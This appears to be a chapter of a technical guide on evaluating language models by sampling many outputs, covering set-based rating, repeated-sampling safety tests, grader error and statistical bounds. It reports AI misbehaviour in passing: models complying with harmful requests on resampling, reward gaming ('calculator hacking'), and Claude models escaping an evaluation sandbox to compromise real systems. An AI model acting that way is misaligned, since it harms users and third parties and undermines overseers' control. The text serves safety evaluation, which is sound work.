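Comparing sets makes less sense for a fault that shows in a single output. Suppose the two models from the preference example give good outputs 90% and 80% of the time on every prompt. A rater compares ten outputs from each, prefers the set with more good ones, and picks at random if there is a tie. The better model wins 73% of these comparisons, up from 55% with one output each. About 38 comparisons would be enough to detect the difference, instead of 780, but the rater would have to read 760 outputs.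 Labelling each output good or bad would detect the same difference with only about 400. A choice between sets also doesn't record how many outputs in each were good, which is what the evaluator wants to know.

### A graph or a plain list

A diagram might spare raters some of the reading. After their interviews with researchers, Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a tool that draws each output as a path from left to right through a graph of words. Paths merge where outputs share a word or use similar words, so common phrases form thick strands near the middle and unusual ones branch off to the sides. Clicking on a word picks out the outputs that contain it, and a list shows the full texts.

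Three experiments compared the graph with a plain scrolling list. People recruited online acted as game designers working on prompts for monsters and places, and each used both displays. The table gives the difference in accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Task | Participants | Used both displays | More accurate display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say which of two sets is more diverse | 47 | 36 | Graph, by 12 points (3 to 21) |
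| Answer questions about 20 outputs to one prompt | 44 | 26 | List, by 5.7 points (1.5 to 9.8) |
| Compare 20 outputs from each of two prompts | 40 | 40 | List, by 10 points (4 to 16) |

The second task included questions about which name appeared most often, roughly what share of the outputs mentioned a given creature, and which of several texts the prompt could never have produced. The third included questions about which of the two prompts a sentence probably came from. Differences in time were not statistically significant in any of the experiments.

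In all three experiments, people said the graph was better for understanding the range of outputs, even though they answered more accurately with the list in two of them. Evaluators therefore shouldn't choose a display by asking raters which one they find more informative.

The graph's success at comparing diversity may not extend beyond variety in wording. Both sets in each comparison came from the same prompt, at temperatures 0.1 apart, and Reif and colleagues counted the set from the higher temperature as more diverse. But Tevet and Berant had found that temperature mostly changes the wording of outputs, not their content. A graph that merges outputs word by word may be especially good at showing differences in wording. Five outputs that say the same thing in different words could appear as separate branches and look varied.

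The comparisons also leave out people who ran out of time with one display, including 18 of the 44 in the second experiment, so the results may not apply to slower readers. The texts were short as well. When Reif and colleagues asked a model for stories about Seattle at temperature 1, the outputs differed so much that the graph was unreadable.

About 80% of participants liked the idea of having the graph and the list together. GROVE normally shows both, but the experiments tested them only separately. The case for providing a summary with the raw outputs behind it is therefore inferred from two separate sets of results.

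### How many outputs people can read

In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) studied people reading between nine and a hundred outputs. They first interviewed eight people who worked with language models, all of whom inspected outputs by hand. One, a start-up founder, had printed a thousand outputs and read them all.

They then gave 24 graduate students two tasks. In one, the students chose among nine rewrites of an email. Most could read all nine within three minutes, and a display that highlighted similar sentences made no measurable difference. In the other, they looked at 25 outputs each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and listed differences between the models. Some people in the pilot found this so exhausting that they asked to stop after about eight minutes. With a plain list, students forgot what they had concluded about one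 model while scrolling to the other.

The special display, which also arranged the outputs in a grid, helped students list more differences between the models. The researchers counted the differences students listed but didn't report how many were real. Making patterns easy to see could also lead people to see ones that come from chance.

In one of eight case studies where people brought their own work, a participant testing a prompt for giving feedback on journalism noticed that it failed once in 50 outputs. She wanted to build the prompt into a web application, which a failure would break. If the true failure rate was 2%, she would have had only an 18% chance of seeing a failure in ten outputs. Even 50 outputs give an imprecise estimate of the rate, since the Wilson interval for one failure in 50 runs from 0.4% to 10.5%.

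Gero and colleagues report that people can usually read fewer than ten outputs with little help, and that few wanted to see many more than a hundred at once. But tolerance varies a lot. One participant, checking for possible trademark confusion, thought ten was about right and couldn't imagine looking at more than 20, even after trying the tool.

### What people conclude from ten outputs

People might trust a model more sensibly if they see ten of its outputs instead of one. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman tested this in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* with 19 participants, nearly all of them graduate students. Each participant considered one question, such as who invented the lightbulb, and saw three displays in an order that varied between participants: a single answer from GPT-4, a plain list of ten answers, and another ten with similar sentences highlighted.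 After each display, they filled in questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the model and how human it seemed.

The display had no statistically significant effect on responses to any of the questionnaires. But with only 19 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that seeing ten outputs makes no difference.

The interviews afterwards were more suggestive. Six of the 19 said that one output wasn't enough to judge how reliable, trustworthy or consistent the model was. One had trusted the single output at first, but called it "useless" after seeing ten. Later work sometimes overstates these findings. Reif and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that a single output fosters undue trust and that several help people understand that the model is probabilistic. Swoopes and colleagues had proposed this as a hypothesis, and found support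 for it only in the interviews.

Some participants wrongly concluded from the ten outputs that a model that keeps giving the same answer is probably right. One said they wouldn't even check Google if the main answer was always the same. Swoopes and colleagues warn against using consistency as a stand-in for accuracy, and one of their questions shows why. The task is to work out which of three unrelated people has an elder brother. Keira is the eldest child in her family and has brothers, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has brothers, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten outputs in the plain list began by naming Keira.

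GPT-4 is an old model, and current models are much better at such puzzles, but any model can be consistently wrong about something. Ten outputs can show that a policy is disposed to give a certain answer nearly every time. To find out whether that answer is correct, the rater has to check it against something other than more outputs.

Wrong answers that agree can be persuasive. In an online experiment, 252 people were asked which European country had the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Sixteen of them gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and then read two or three passages that all named Germany as the answer. Fifteen of the sixteen changed their minds. All three people who started out right and read a single wrong passage also changed their minds, so the agreement may have added little to the effect of one confident text.

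When the passages contradicted each other, people rated the AI as less capable and were less likely to abandon their own answer. Two conflicting passages also improved people's reading comprehension scores, after adjustment for how many passages were correct. Three conflicting passages didn't improve the scores, perhaps because there was more to read and people could side with the majority. An evaluator who wants raters to notice inconsistency can't assume that showing more outputs will work better.

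Raters might also judge a whole set by a single striking output. People often treat one bad act as a sign of character, so a rater who finds one cruel output among ten may call the model cruel and pay little attention to the other nine. None of these studies tested for this, although in Tevet and Berant's pilots, poor writing similarly lowered people's ratings of variety. Raters may also notice a habit and like it, as many users seem to have liked GPT-4o's flattery.

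### Preferences between sets

Developers can also train a model on preferences between sets of outputs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, give the example of asking an image model for "a software engineer". There is no reason to prefer either a picture of a man or a picture of a woman, but six pictures that include both may well be better than six pictures of men. Preferences between single pictures can't express this, however many raters are asked.

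Their method extends *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO scores an output by how much more probable it has become under the policy since training began. Wang and colleagues score a set by averaging the scores of its outputs, then apply the Bradley–Terry formula to sets:

The probability that a rater prefers the set of outputs G to the set G′, given prompt x, is P(G ≻ G′ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(s(G) − s(G′))), where s(G) is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the outputs y in G.

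Here π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the original policy, and β is a constant the developer chooses. Training adjusts π to make the preferred sets as likely as possible to win.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on pictures of people in various occupations. They made preferred sets of six pictures that mixed men and women of three races, and took the rejected sets from an existing image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. They measured the results with the Simpson index, the chance that two pictures drawn at random fall into different categories. An even mix would score 0.5 for gender and 0.67 for race.

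| Training | Gender | Race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Imitating the preferred pictures | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| Comparing single pictures (DPO) | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| Comparing sets of six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

If every occupation had the same gender mix, the scores would correspond to a 94–6 split before training, 83–17 after training on comparisons of single pictures, and 77–23 after training on comparisons of sets. Comparing sets worked best, but simply training the model to imitate balanced pictures produced most of the improvement.

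The method also worked on text. When Wang and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 8B for a random whole number, it strongly favoured 7. They trained one copy on sets of numbers and another on single numbers, and the copy trained on sets spread its answers more evenly on 80% of test prompts. In fiction, training on sets made the mix of genres more even, though sets of three did slightly better than sets of five with this version of the method.

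In the picture, number and fiction experiments, Wang and colleagues decided in advance which sets were better rather than having people choose between them. The results therefore show that a policy can learn from preferences between sets, but not that human raters could supply those preferences reliably.

The formula also can't fully express a preference for variety. A set's score is the average of its members' scores, so a mixed set can never score above both an all-male set and an all-female one. Training can still help when the original policy draws nearly all software engineers as men, because almost every comparison then pushes towards drawing more women. But nothing in the formula indicates when the mix is even.

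For judging ordinary quality, comparing sets of outputs is useful mainly when the labels are unreliable. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues labeled every output from a large Llama model as better than every output from a small one, which is true on average but wrong for some pairs. Comparing sets averaged out many of these mistakes and produced a better model after training. When they had GPT-4o label the comparisons instead, sets had no advantage over single outputs.

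### A protocol for judging sets

No one has tested the following procedure as a whole. Some of its steps have experimental support, and others follow from how sampling works.

1. Fix k, the number of outputs per prompt, before drawing any. About ten is a sensible number for people reading without special software, going by Tevet and Berant's pilots and the observations of Gero and colleagues. The reason for fixing it in advance is mathematical. If the true rate is 10% and an evaluator keeps drawing until the first unsafe output, then reports one divided by the number drawn, the average report will be about 26%.

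2. Draw the outputs at the settings that users get, including the temperature and any standing instructions. This follows from what a policy is, and the HUSE results show how much even a modest change in temperature can matter. Swoopes and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 so that ten outputs would differ noticeably. That suited their experiment, but it would mislead anyone measuring how varied a product's outputs are at a lower setting.

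3. Show raters every output, in random order, without replacing poor ones or removing duplicates. This step is reasoned too. If nine outputs out of ten give one answer and the tenth gives another, removing duplicates makes the two answers look equally common.

4. Have raters label each output before they judge the set. Tevet and Berant used a smaller version of this step when they asked about the quality of one output first. Extending it to all k is untested, but it leaves a count that no striking output can distort. Labels given in one sitting may still affect each other, because a mediocre output can look good after a terrible one. An evaluator who needs a precise rate should have other raters label the outputs separately.

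5. Ask for an estimated frequency before asking for a verdict. Reif and colleagues offered bands such as 6–15% and 16–30%, and people estimated percentages more accurately from a list than from a graph. With only ten outputs, it is simpler to ask "how many of the ten?" A rater who marked one output as unsafe but remembers three or four has probably given that one too much weight. This use of the question as a check is reasoned, not tested.

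6. Finally, ask what the outputs have in common, and test the answer on new outputs. Any ten texts will share something by chance, so the set that suggested a pattern can't also confirm it. If a rater notices that seven of the ten open with a compliment, the evaluator can draw one output for each of several hundred other prompts and have raters count the compliments.

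## Asking the same question again when testing safety

A model that refuses a harmful request once might still give an unsafe output 0.1%, 10% or 50% of the time when given the same prompt. One refusal does little to distinguish these rates, but sampling 20 outputs works much better. The chance that all 20 are safe is 98% if the unsafe rate is 0.1%, 12% if it is 10%, and about one in a million if it is 50%.

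If a model gives an unsafe output 50% of the time, a user who keeps resending the request would get one after two tries on average. At 10% the average would be ten tries, and at 0.1% it would be a thousand.

### Four ways to sum up repeated labels

An evaluator who has drawn k outputs for each prompt may report any of four numbers:

- the average rate, which here is the share of all outputs that are unsafe;
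- the *flip rate*, which is the share of prompts that receive more than one kind of label;
- the share of prompts that are safe every time in k tries;
- the share of prompts that are unsafe at least once in k tries.

Here are all four for an invented test with ten outputs for each of four prompts.

| Prompt | Unsafe outputs | Label flips | Safe every time | Unsafe at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
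| 1 | 0 of 10 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | 1 of 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | No | No | Yes |
| Summary | 40% | 50% | 25% | 75% |

The last two columns always add up to 100%. The flip rate is the easiest measure to misread. It would be zero for a model that complied with every harmful request, and here it treats prompts 2 and 3 alike and leaves out prompt 4, the worst of the four.

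Only the average rate has an expected value that doesn't depend on k. A prompt with rate p is safe every time with probability (1 − p)^k, and unsafe at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose the true rates for the four prompts are 0%, 10%, 50% and 100%. The expected share that are unsafe at least once is then 40% with one output per prompt, 66% with ten and 75% with a hundred. (With ten, prompt 2 would look perfectly safe in about a third of tests.)

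A figure for "at least once" therefore can't be interpreted without k, the number of tries per prompt, and evaluators can fairly compare two such figures only when k is the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises comparisons in which one way of provoking unsafe outputs gets 392 tries per prompt and another gets one. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing an unsafe output on each try, it has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries. The paper likens this to comparing two-year survival among treated patients with three-year survival among untreated ones.

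The right summary statistic depends on the risk. An operator who wants to know how many unsafe outputs users will receive needs the average rate of unsafe outputs over a realistic mix of prompts. To assess the risk from people who keep resending a refused request, the operator needs the share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe output in k samples, where k is the number of times such a person might try.

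### Why one output is often right although many prompts flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen measured how often a model refuses a prompt on one attempt but not on another. He tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 876 harmful prompts from two public test sets. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five seeds each. An automated grader labelled every output as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label.

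That sounds as though a single label is close to worthless. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the model Larsen studied most closely, one output matched the prompt's most common label 92.5% of the time, according to the October 2026 revision of the paper. At a fixed temperature, agreement ranged from 98.7% under greedy decoding to 90.3% at temperature 1. (An earlier version gave 92.4% overall, and 97.7% and 94.2% for those two settings.)

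Both results can hold because most prompts that flip still have a clear majority. If 19 of 20 outputs refuse, the prompt counts as flipping, but an output picked at random matches the majority 95% of the time. Every mismatch comes from prompts that flip, because the outputs for other prompts all agree. On the prompts that flip, a single output disagreed with the majority about a quarter of the time.

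These results are reassuring for an evaluator who scores a model across hundreds of prompts, because errors on single prompts largely cancel in an average. For example, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts flipped between repeated runs under greedy decoding. The flips nearly cancelled, so the paper's main measure of harm moved by only 0.01 to 0.06.

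The results are much less reassuring for anyone who wants to call a particular prompt safe. If a model complies in 6 of 20 outputs and refuses in the rest, the majority label is "refusal". A single refusal therefore counts as correct in Larsen's figures, although nearly one user in three would get help. His advice on sample size has the same weakness, because he also chose the sizes to match the majority label. He recommends one output under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling temperatures. With three outputs, a prompt with an unsafe rate of 10% would look entirely safe 73% of the time.

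The flip rate also depends on what counts as a different label. Averaged over the four models, it was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. So a model complied fully in some outputs but not in others on only about one prompt in nine.

Outputs were far less consistent on some subjects than on others. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 requests involving copyright. On 89% of these, fewer than 16 of the 20 outputs agreed. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were that unstable. Inconsistency about reproducing copyrighted passages is less worrying than inconsistency about weapons, so evaluators should look at which prompts flip before treating a high flip rate as a sign of danger.

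Pooling outputs from four temperatures also mixes four output distributions, and a user normally gets outputs from only one of them. At temperature 1 alone, with five outputs per prompt, the flip rate was 12.6% for Gemma 3 12B and between 18% and 24% for the other three models.

### Stress tests with a hundred outputs per prompt

Engineers sometimes run a component under harsh conditions to make its faults appear sooner. Keita Broadwater adapted this idea in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, using 90 prompts that covered 18 kinds of risk. In a shallow test of three outputs per prompt at temperature zero, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. When Broadwater drew 100 outputs per prompt at the same temperature, 19.5% of Gemma's outputs counted as failures, compared with 7.8% of GPT-OSS's. He concludes that shallow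 testing can hide large differences between models.

Something besides the number of outputs must also have differed between the two tests, because drawing more outputs doesn't change the expected average. The shallow test gave full marks for a safe output, half marks for one that failed to refuse clearly, and none for the rest. Applying that rule to the labels from the longer test gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. The shallow test's three outputs per prompt should have produced roughly the same scores, but its actual scores were too different for chance to explain.

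Broadwater also found that, for all four models he tested, fewer prompts were free of failures after 100 tries than after three. This is expected even if a model is equally safe in both tests, because each prompt has more chances to fail in the longer one.

The breakdown of the failures is more informative. Most of Gemma's were outputs with no explicit refusal, while most of GPT-OSS's were gibberish. Counting only harmful outputs, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%, a ratio of about 4. The ratio is 2.5 if all failures count, and 11 if missing refusals count but gibberish doesn't.

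### Requiring the right answer every time

Tests of accuracy involve the same choice of how to summarize repeated answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related questions. A model answers each question four times and passes a family only if all 16 answers are right (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

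The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but passed an average of 85.8% of families. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for at least one success in several tries, all five scored 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most families, 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

The gap between 97% and 86% also shows how the mistakes are spread. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would pass only 61% of families. If it got every answer wrong in some families and every answer right in the rest, it would pass 97%. The actual figure of 86% lies between the two, so mistakes cluster on certain questions without being completely predictable.

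These scores measure performance on known weak spots, not in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. Many human raters would presumably also fail to get 16 out of 16, since Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

Unsafe behaviour seems to cluster in the same way. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested agents up to ten times on each of a set of scenarios designed to provoke unsafe actions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3% of scenarios in a single run and 11% at least once in ten runs. For the much older GPT-4o, the figures were 23% and 51%. If all scenarios had been equally risky for each model, ten runs would have produced at least one failure in 26% of scenarios for GPT-5.6 Sol and 93% for GPT-4o. Each model failed some scenarios often and many rarely or never. A few repeats will therefore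 find many of the scenarios a model is prone to fail, although some failures appeared only after more runs.

### Graders flip too

Automated graders produced nearly all the labels in these safety studies. Larsen used Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Broadwater used GPT-4o-mini and checked 100 of its more than 72,000 labels by hand. When a label changes from one output to the next, the tested model may have behaved differently, or the grader may have labelled similar behaviour differently.

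In Tamba's tests, described earlier, graders reversed their verdicts on identical material. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which graders repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Larsen's two graders agreed with each other on 89% of outputs. For the same outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 32% based on one grader's labels and 27% based on the other's.

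To estimate how much of the flipping came from grader error, Larsen took the two models whose outputs both graders had labelled and kept only the outputs on which the graders agreed. The flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He treats the difference as an upper limit on the effect of grader error, because some of the discarded outputs may have reflected real changes in behaviour that were hard to classify. This assumes that the graders don't make the same mistakes, since an output that both misjudge in the same way stays in the data and can still create a false flip.

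Disagreements of this kind matter more when the summary is "unsafe at least once", because one mistaken label among many can change the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each, at its software's default temperature. One grader counted any output without a listed refusal phrase as a success for the person asking, and found at least one success for all 50 requests. Two other graders found at least one for 80% and 50% of the requests. The 100% result does not show that any of the outputs contained useful harmful information, since that grader only looked for refusal phrases.

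### Ten thousand outputs per prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeated queries many more times. They sent 313 harmful queries to five open-weight models and drew 10,000 outputs for each query at temperature 1, partly to check a less compute-intensive method called importance sampling. They also drew one output per query under greedy decoding. A small language model trained to grade the outputs scored each one in steps from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

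| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy output | Queries with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rises from 1.6% to 74%, or from 5 queries to about 232. This rise can't be attributed to the extra tries alone, because the single-output test used greedy decoding and the repeated test sampled at temperature 1, which is a different policy. A fair baseline would be one output per query at temperature 1.

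A model can reach the 74% while rarely giving harmful outputs. If every query had the same rate, one harmful output in about 7,400 would be enough. The rates vary a lot between queries, but the table alone doesn't show whether a query produced a harmful output once in 10,000 tries or 5,000 times, and only the first could reasonably count as safe for a user who asks once.

The number of tries can change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful outputs to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B until they had drawn about 1,000 outputs per query, after which the order reversed. Both rankings are correct, but the first applies to people who try a few times and the second to individuals or large groups of users who make thousands of tries in total.

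Grader error is a more serious objection. Suppose a model never responds harmfully to a certain query, but the grader has a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 outputs, the grader has a 63% chance of flagging that query at least once. An error this rare would barely change an average rate, yet it could produce most of the 74%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that graders make mistakes, but they report neither a false-positive rate nor a human check of the flagged outputs.

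The paper's table offers some reassurance about grader errors. The same grader flagged only 17.9% of queries for Olmo-3-7B. Even if all those flags were mistakes, a false-positive rate of about 2 in 100,000 would explain them. At that rate, at least 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's queries would still have produced a truly harmful output. But the rate may be higher for Llama, because its safe outputs may be worded in ways that confuse the grader more often, and the Olmo figure could itself consist largely of errors.

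People could settle the question by reading few outputs. A query belongs in the right-hand column as soon as someone confirms one harmful output, so if all the flags were correct, reading 232 of the 3.13 million outputs would be enough to confirm Llama's figure. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a check of this kind, in which two people reviewed 400 outputs that a grader had marked as harmful. It reports that repeated sampling was often less prone to false positives because most of the flagged runs contained several harmful outputs. When a query has only one flagged output in 10,000, a single grader error would misclassify it, so reviewers should read those outputs first.

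## Reading a safety test with few or no unsafe outputs

An evaluator reads 300 outputs, each to a different prompt picked at random from those users send, and correctly labels all of them safe. The model may never give an unsafe output, but a model that gives one in every 500 on average would also produce 300 safe outputs 55% of the time.

A clean result does make high rates implausible. If the average rate is p, the chance that n independent outputs are all safe is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls as p rises, and the evaluator can work out the rate at which it is only 5%:

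(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The *upper 95% bound* is the rate p of unsafe outputs at which a model would produce none in n samples one time in 20, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. A model with a higher rate would pass less often than that. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

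| Outputs, all safe | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Reading time at a minute each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 1.7 hours |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 17 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | 500 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 1,667 hours |

Suppose a model produces 1 unsafe output in every 10,000. A test of 1,000 outputs has only a 9.5% chance of including an unsafe one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 outputs, which would take one rater twelve and a half working weeks at one output a minute. Even at this low rate, if 100 million ChatGPT users each received one output a day, about 10,000 outputs a day would be unsafe.

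Statistics software often gives a slightly higher bound. Bowyer and colleagues include an exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, in their sample code. It allows up to a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit after a test with no unsafe outputs is about 3.7/n. They find that the interval is usually wider than it needs to be.

The upper bound also isn't a best guess of the rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues needed a best guess to compare rates by dividing one by another, which fails if either is zero. They used *Jeffreys smoothing*, which adds 0.5 to the number of unsafe outputs and 1 to the total number of outputs. Zero in 100,000 then becomes 0.0005%, a sixth of the upper bound.

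If the test turns up a few unsafe outputs, the evaluator can replace the 3 in the rule of three with 4.7 for one unsafe output, 6.3 for two or 7.8 for three. One unsafe output in 1,000 therefore gives an upper bound of 0.47%. That is less than half the 1% bound from a test of 300 outputs with none unsafe, so one failure in a large test may be better evidence of safety than no failures in a small test.

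A clean test, meaning one with no unsafe outputs, is weaker evidence if the developer could keep testing until one came out clean. A model that gives unsafe outputs 1% of the time has a 37% chance of giving none in a test of 100 outputs. If the developer runs the test five times, making small changes in between that don't affect that rate, the chance of at least one clean result is 90%. A reader should ask how many tests came before the published one.

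All these bounds apply only to the conditions that the evaluator sampled. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, had a model that was soon to be released write the next output, and counted misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had first appeared in GPT-5.1, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 outputs. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000. Chance can't explain an error that large, and they attribute most of it to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

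### Thirty outputs for each of a thousand prompts

Resampling the same prompts is not a reliable way to reach the lower rows of the table, because the rule of three assumes independent outputs, and outputs to the same prompt tend to get the same label. If an evaluator draws 30 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts and all 30,000 are safe, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.01% on the average unsafe rate, which may be too low.

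The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this tendency. In the earlier notation it is B/(B + W), the between-prompt share of the total variance. It is 0 if every prompt has the same rate and 1 if each prompt is either always safe or always unsafe. With N prompts and K outputs for each, the number of independent outputs that would estimate the average equally well is

effective sample size = NK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

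With a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 outputs have an effective sample size of 30,000/15.5, or about 1,900. The upper bound rises from 0.01% to about 0.155%. Drawing more outputs for the same prompts would barely lower it, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by the correlation, which is 2,000 here.

For example, suppose a few prompts produce an unsafe output half the time and all others never do, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Thirty outputs from one of these prompts would almost certainly include an unsafe one, so if the test finds no unsafe outputs, its 1,000 prompts almost certainly contain none of them. By the rule of three, such prompts could still make up as much as 0.3% of all prompts. Since each is unsafe half the time, the average rate of unsafe outputs could be as high as 0.15%.

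Other patterns with the same correlation give different bounds. If per-prompt rates follow a beta distribution, the bound is about 0.075%. The formula is a reasonable guide, but a clean test can't show which pattern applies or what the correlation is, since every label is the same. An evaluator could borrow a correlation from tests of similar models. For the programming problems that Zhou and colleagues studied, the median correlation was about 0.75, which would make the 30,000 outputs equivalent to about 1,300 independent ones. A cautious evaluator would assume a correlation of 1 and count only the prompts, which gives a bound of 0.3%.

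For a claim about only the 1,000 prompts on the list, the bound of 0.01% does hold.

### Mistakes that outnumber the unsafe outputs

So far, we have assumed that every label is correct. Suppose instead that 10 of 100,000 outputs are unsafe, and that a rater catches 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The rater will flag about 9 unsafe outputs and 100 harmless ones. More than 90% of the flags are mistakes, and the share of outputs flagged is about 11 times the true unsafe rate, even though 99.9% of the rater's labels are right.

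If the evaluator knows how often the rater makes each kind of mistake, a formula can correct the estimate. Let s be the share of unsafe outputs that the rater catches, e the false-positive rate and f the share of all outputs flagged. Flags come from both unsafe and harmless outputs, so

f = s × p + e × (1 − p), which gives p = (f − e) / (s − e).

In the example, f is 0.109%, so p is (0.109% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.01%, which is correct.

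This works neatly because the example uses the expected number of flags. In a real test, the number of false flags varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10, which is as large as the number of unsafe outputs. Two such tests could easily produce 88 and 130 flags, which the formula would turn into rates of −0.013% and 0.033%.

A larger test would reduce this variation, but it wouldn't correct a wrong value for e. If the rater's false-positive rate is 0.12% and the evaluator assumes it is 0.1%, the formula will give about 0.032% on average, about three times the true rate. Measuring e with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 100,000 outputs already known to be harmless, and that error would still be as large as the true rate. When the true rate is far below the false-positive rate, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either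 can be larger than the true rate.

Automated graders have the same problem. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to label about 1.3 million conversations and reported rates per 100,000 outputs. They warn that the graders may be imperfect. After a model's release, they check each prediction by running the same grader on real conversations. If the grader wrongly flags 10 harmless outputs in every 100,000, it adds about 10 to both the predicted and observed rates, so the two could agree closely even if most of the flags were wrong.

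Finding no unsafe outputs is also weaker evidence of safety if the rater may have missed some. If a rater catches a share s of unsafe outputs, the upper bound on the unsafe rate becomes 3/(s × n). Catching 90% of them raises the bound slightly, while catching half doubles it. Psychologists have found that people searching for something, such as a weapon in luggage scans, miss it more often when it is rare. A rater may therefore miss a larger share of unsafe outputs after reading 5,000 harmless ones in a row than in a short training session where half the examples were unsafe.

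### Screening by machine, then by people

When unsafe outputs are rare, evaluators usually screen every output with software, read the ones it flags, and read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many unsafe outputs the software missed.

Suppose the software, like the rater above, catches 90% of unsafe outputs but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. From the same 100,000 outputs, it will flag about 9 that are unsafe and 1,000 that are harmless. People can read these in 17 hours, instead of the 1,667 it would take to read all 100,000. If they judge every flagged output correctly, they will discard all the harmless ones, so wrongly flagged outputs add only reading time.

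Estimating what the software missed is much harder. Say people read 1,000 of the roughly 99,000 unflagged outputs and find them all safe. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged outputs could still be unsafe. That is nearly 300 outputs, over 30 times as many as people confirmed. To be 95% sure that the software missed fewer than ten, they would need to read about 26,000 unflagged outputs, which would take more than 400 hours. A modest sample can reveal a common kind of unsafe output that the software overlooks, but it can't show that the software misses very few.

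It takes less work to plant known unsafe outputs among the others and count how many the software flags. If it flags 90 of 100, its catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%, so if nine of the natural outputs it flags are confirmed unsafe, the true total is probably about ten. This assumes that the planted outputs are as hard to spot as natural ones. If they all come from past failures, the software may catch them and still miss new kinds of failure.

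According to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs for security incidents and found three, across six runs, in which Claude models had reached the public internet and compromised real systems. That is about one run in 23,500. But runs within an incident may share a cause, so treating the six as independent events would make the rate look more certain than it is.

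The search had also missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering records for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

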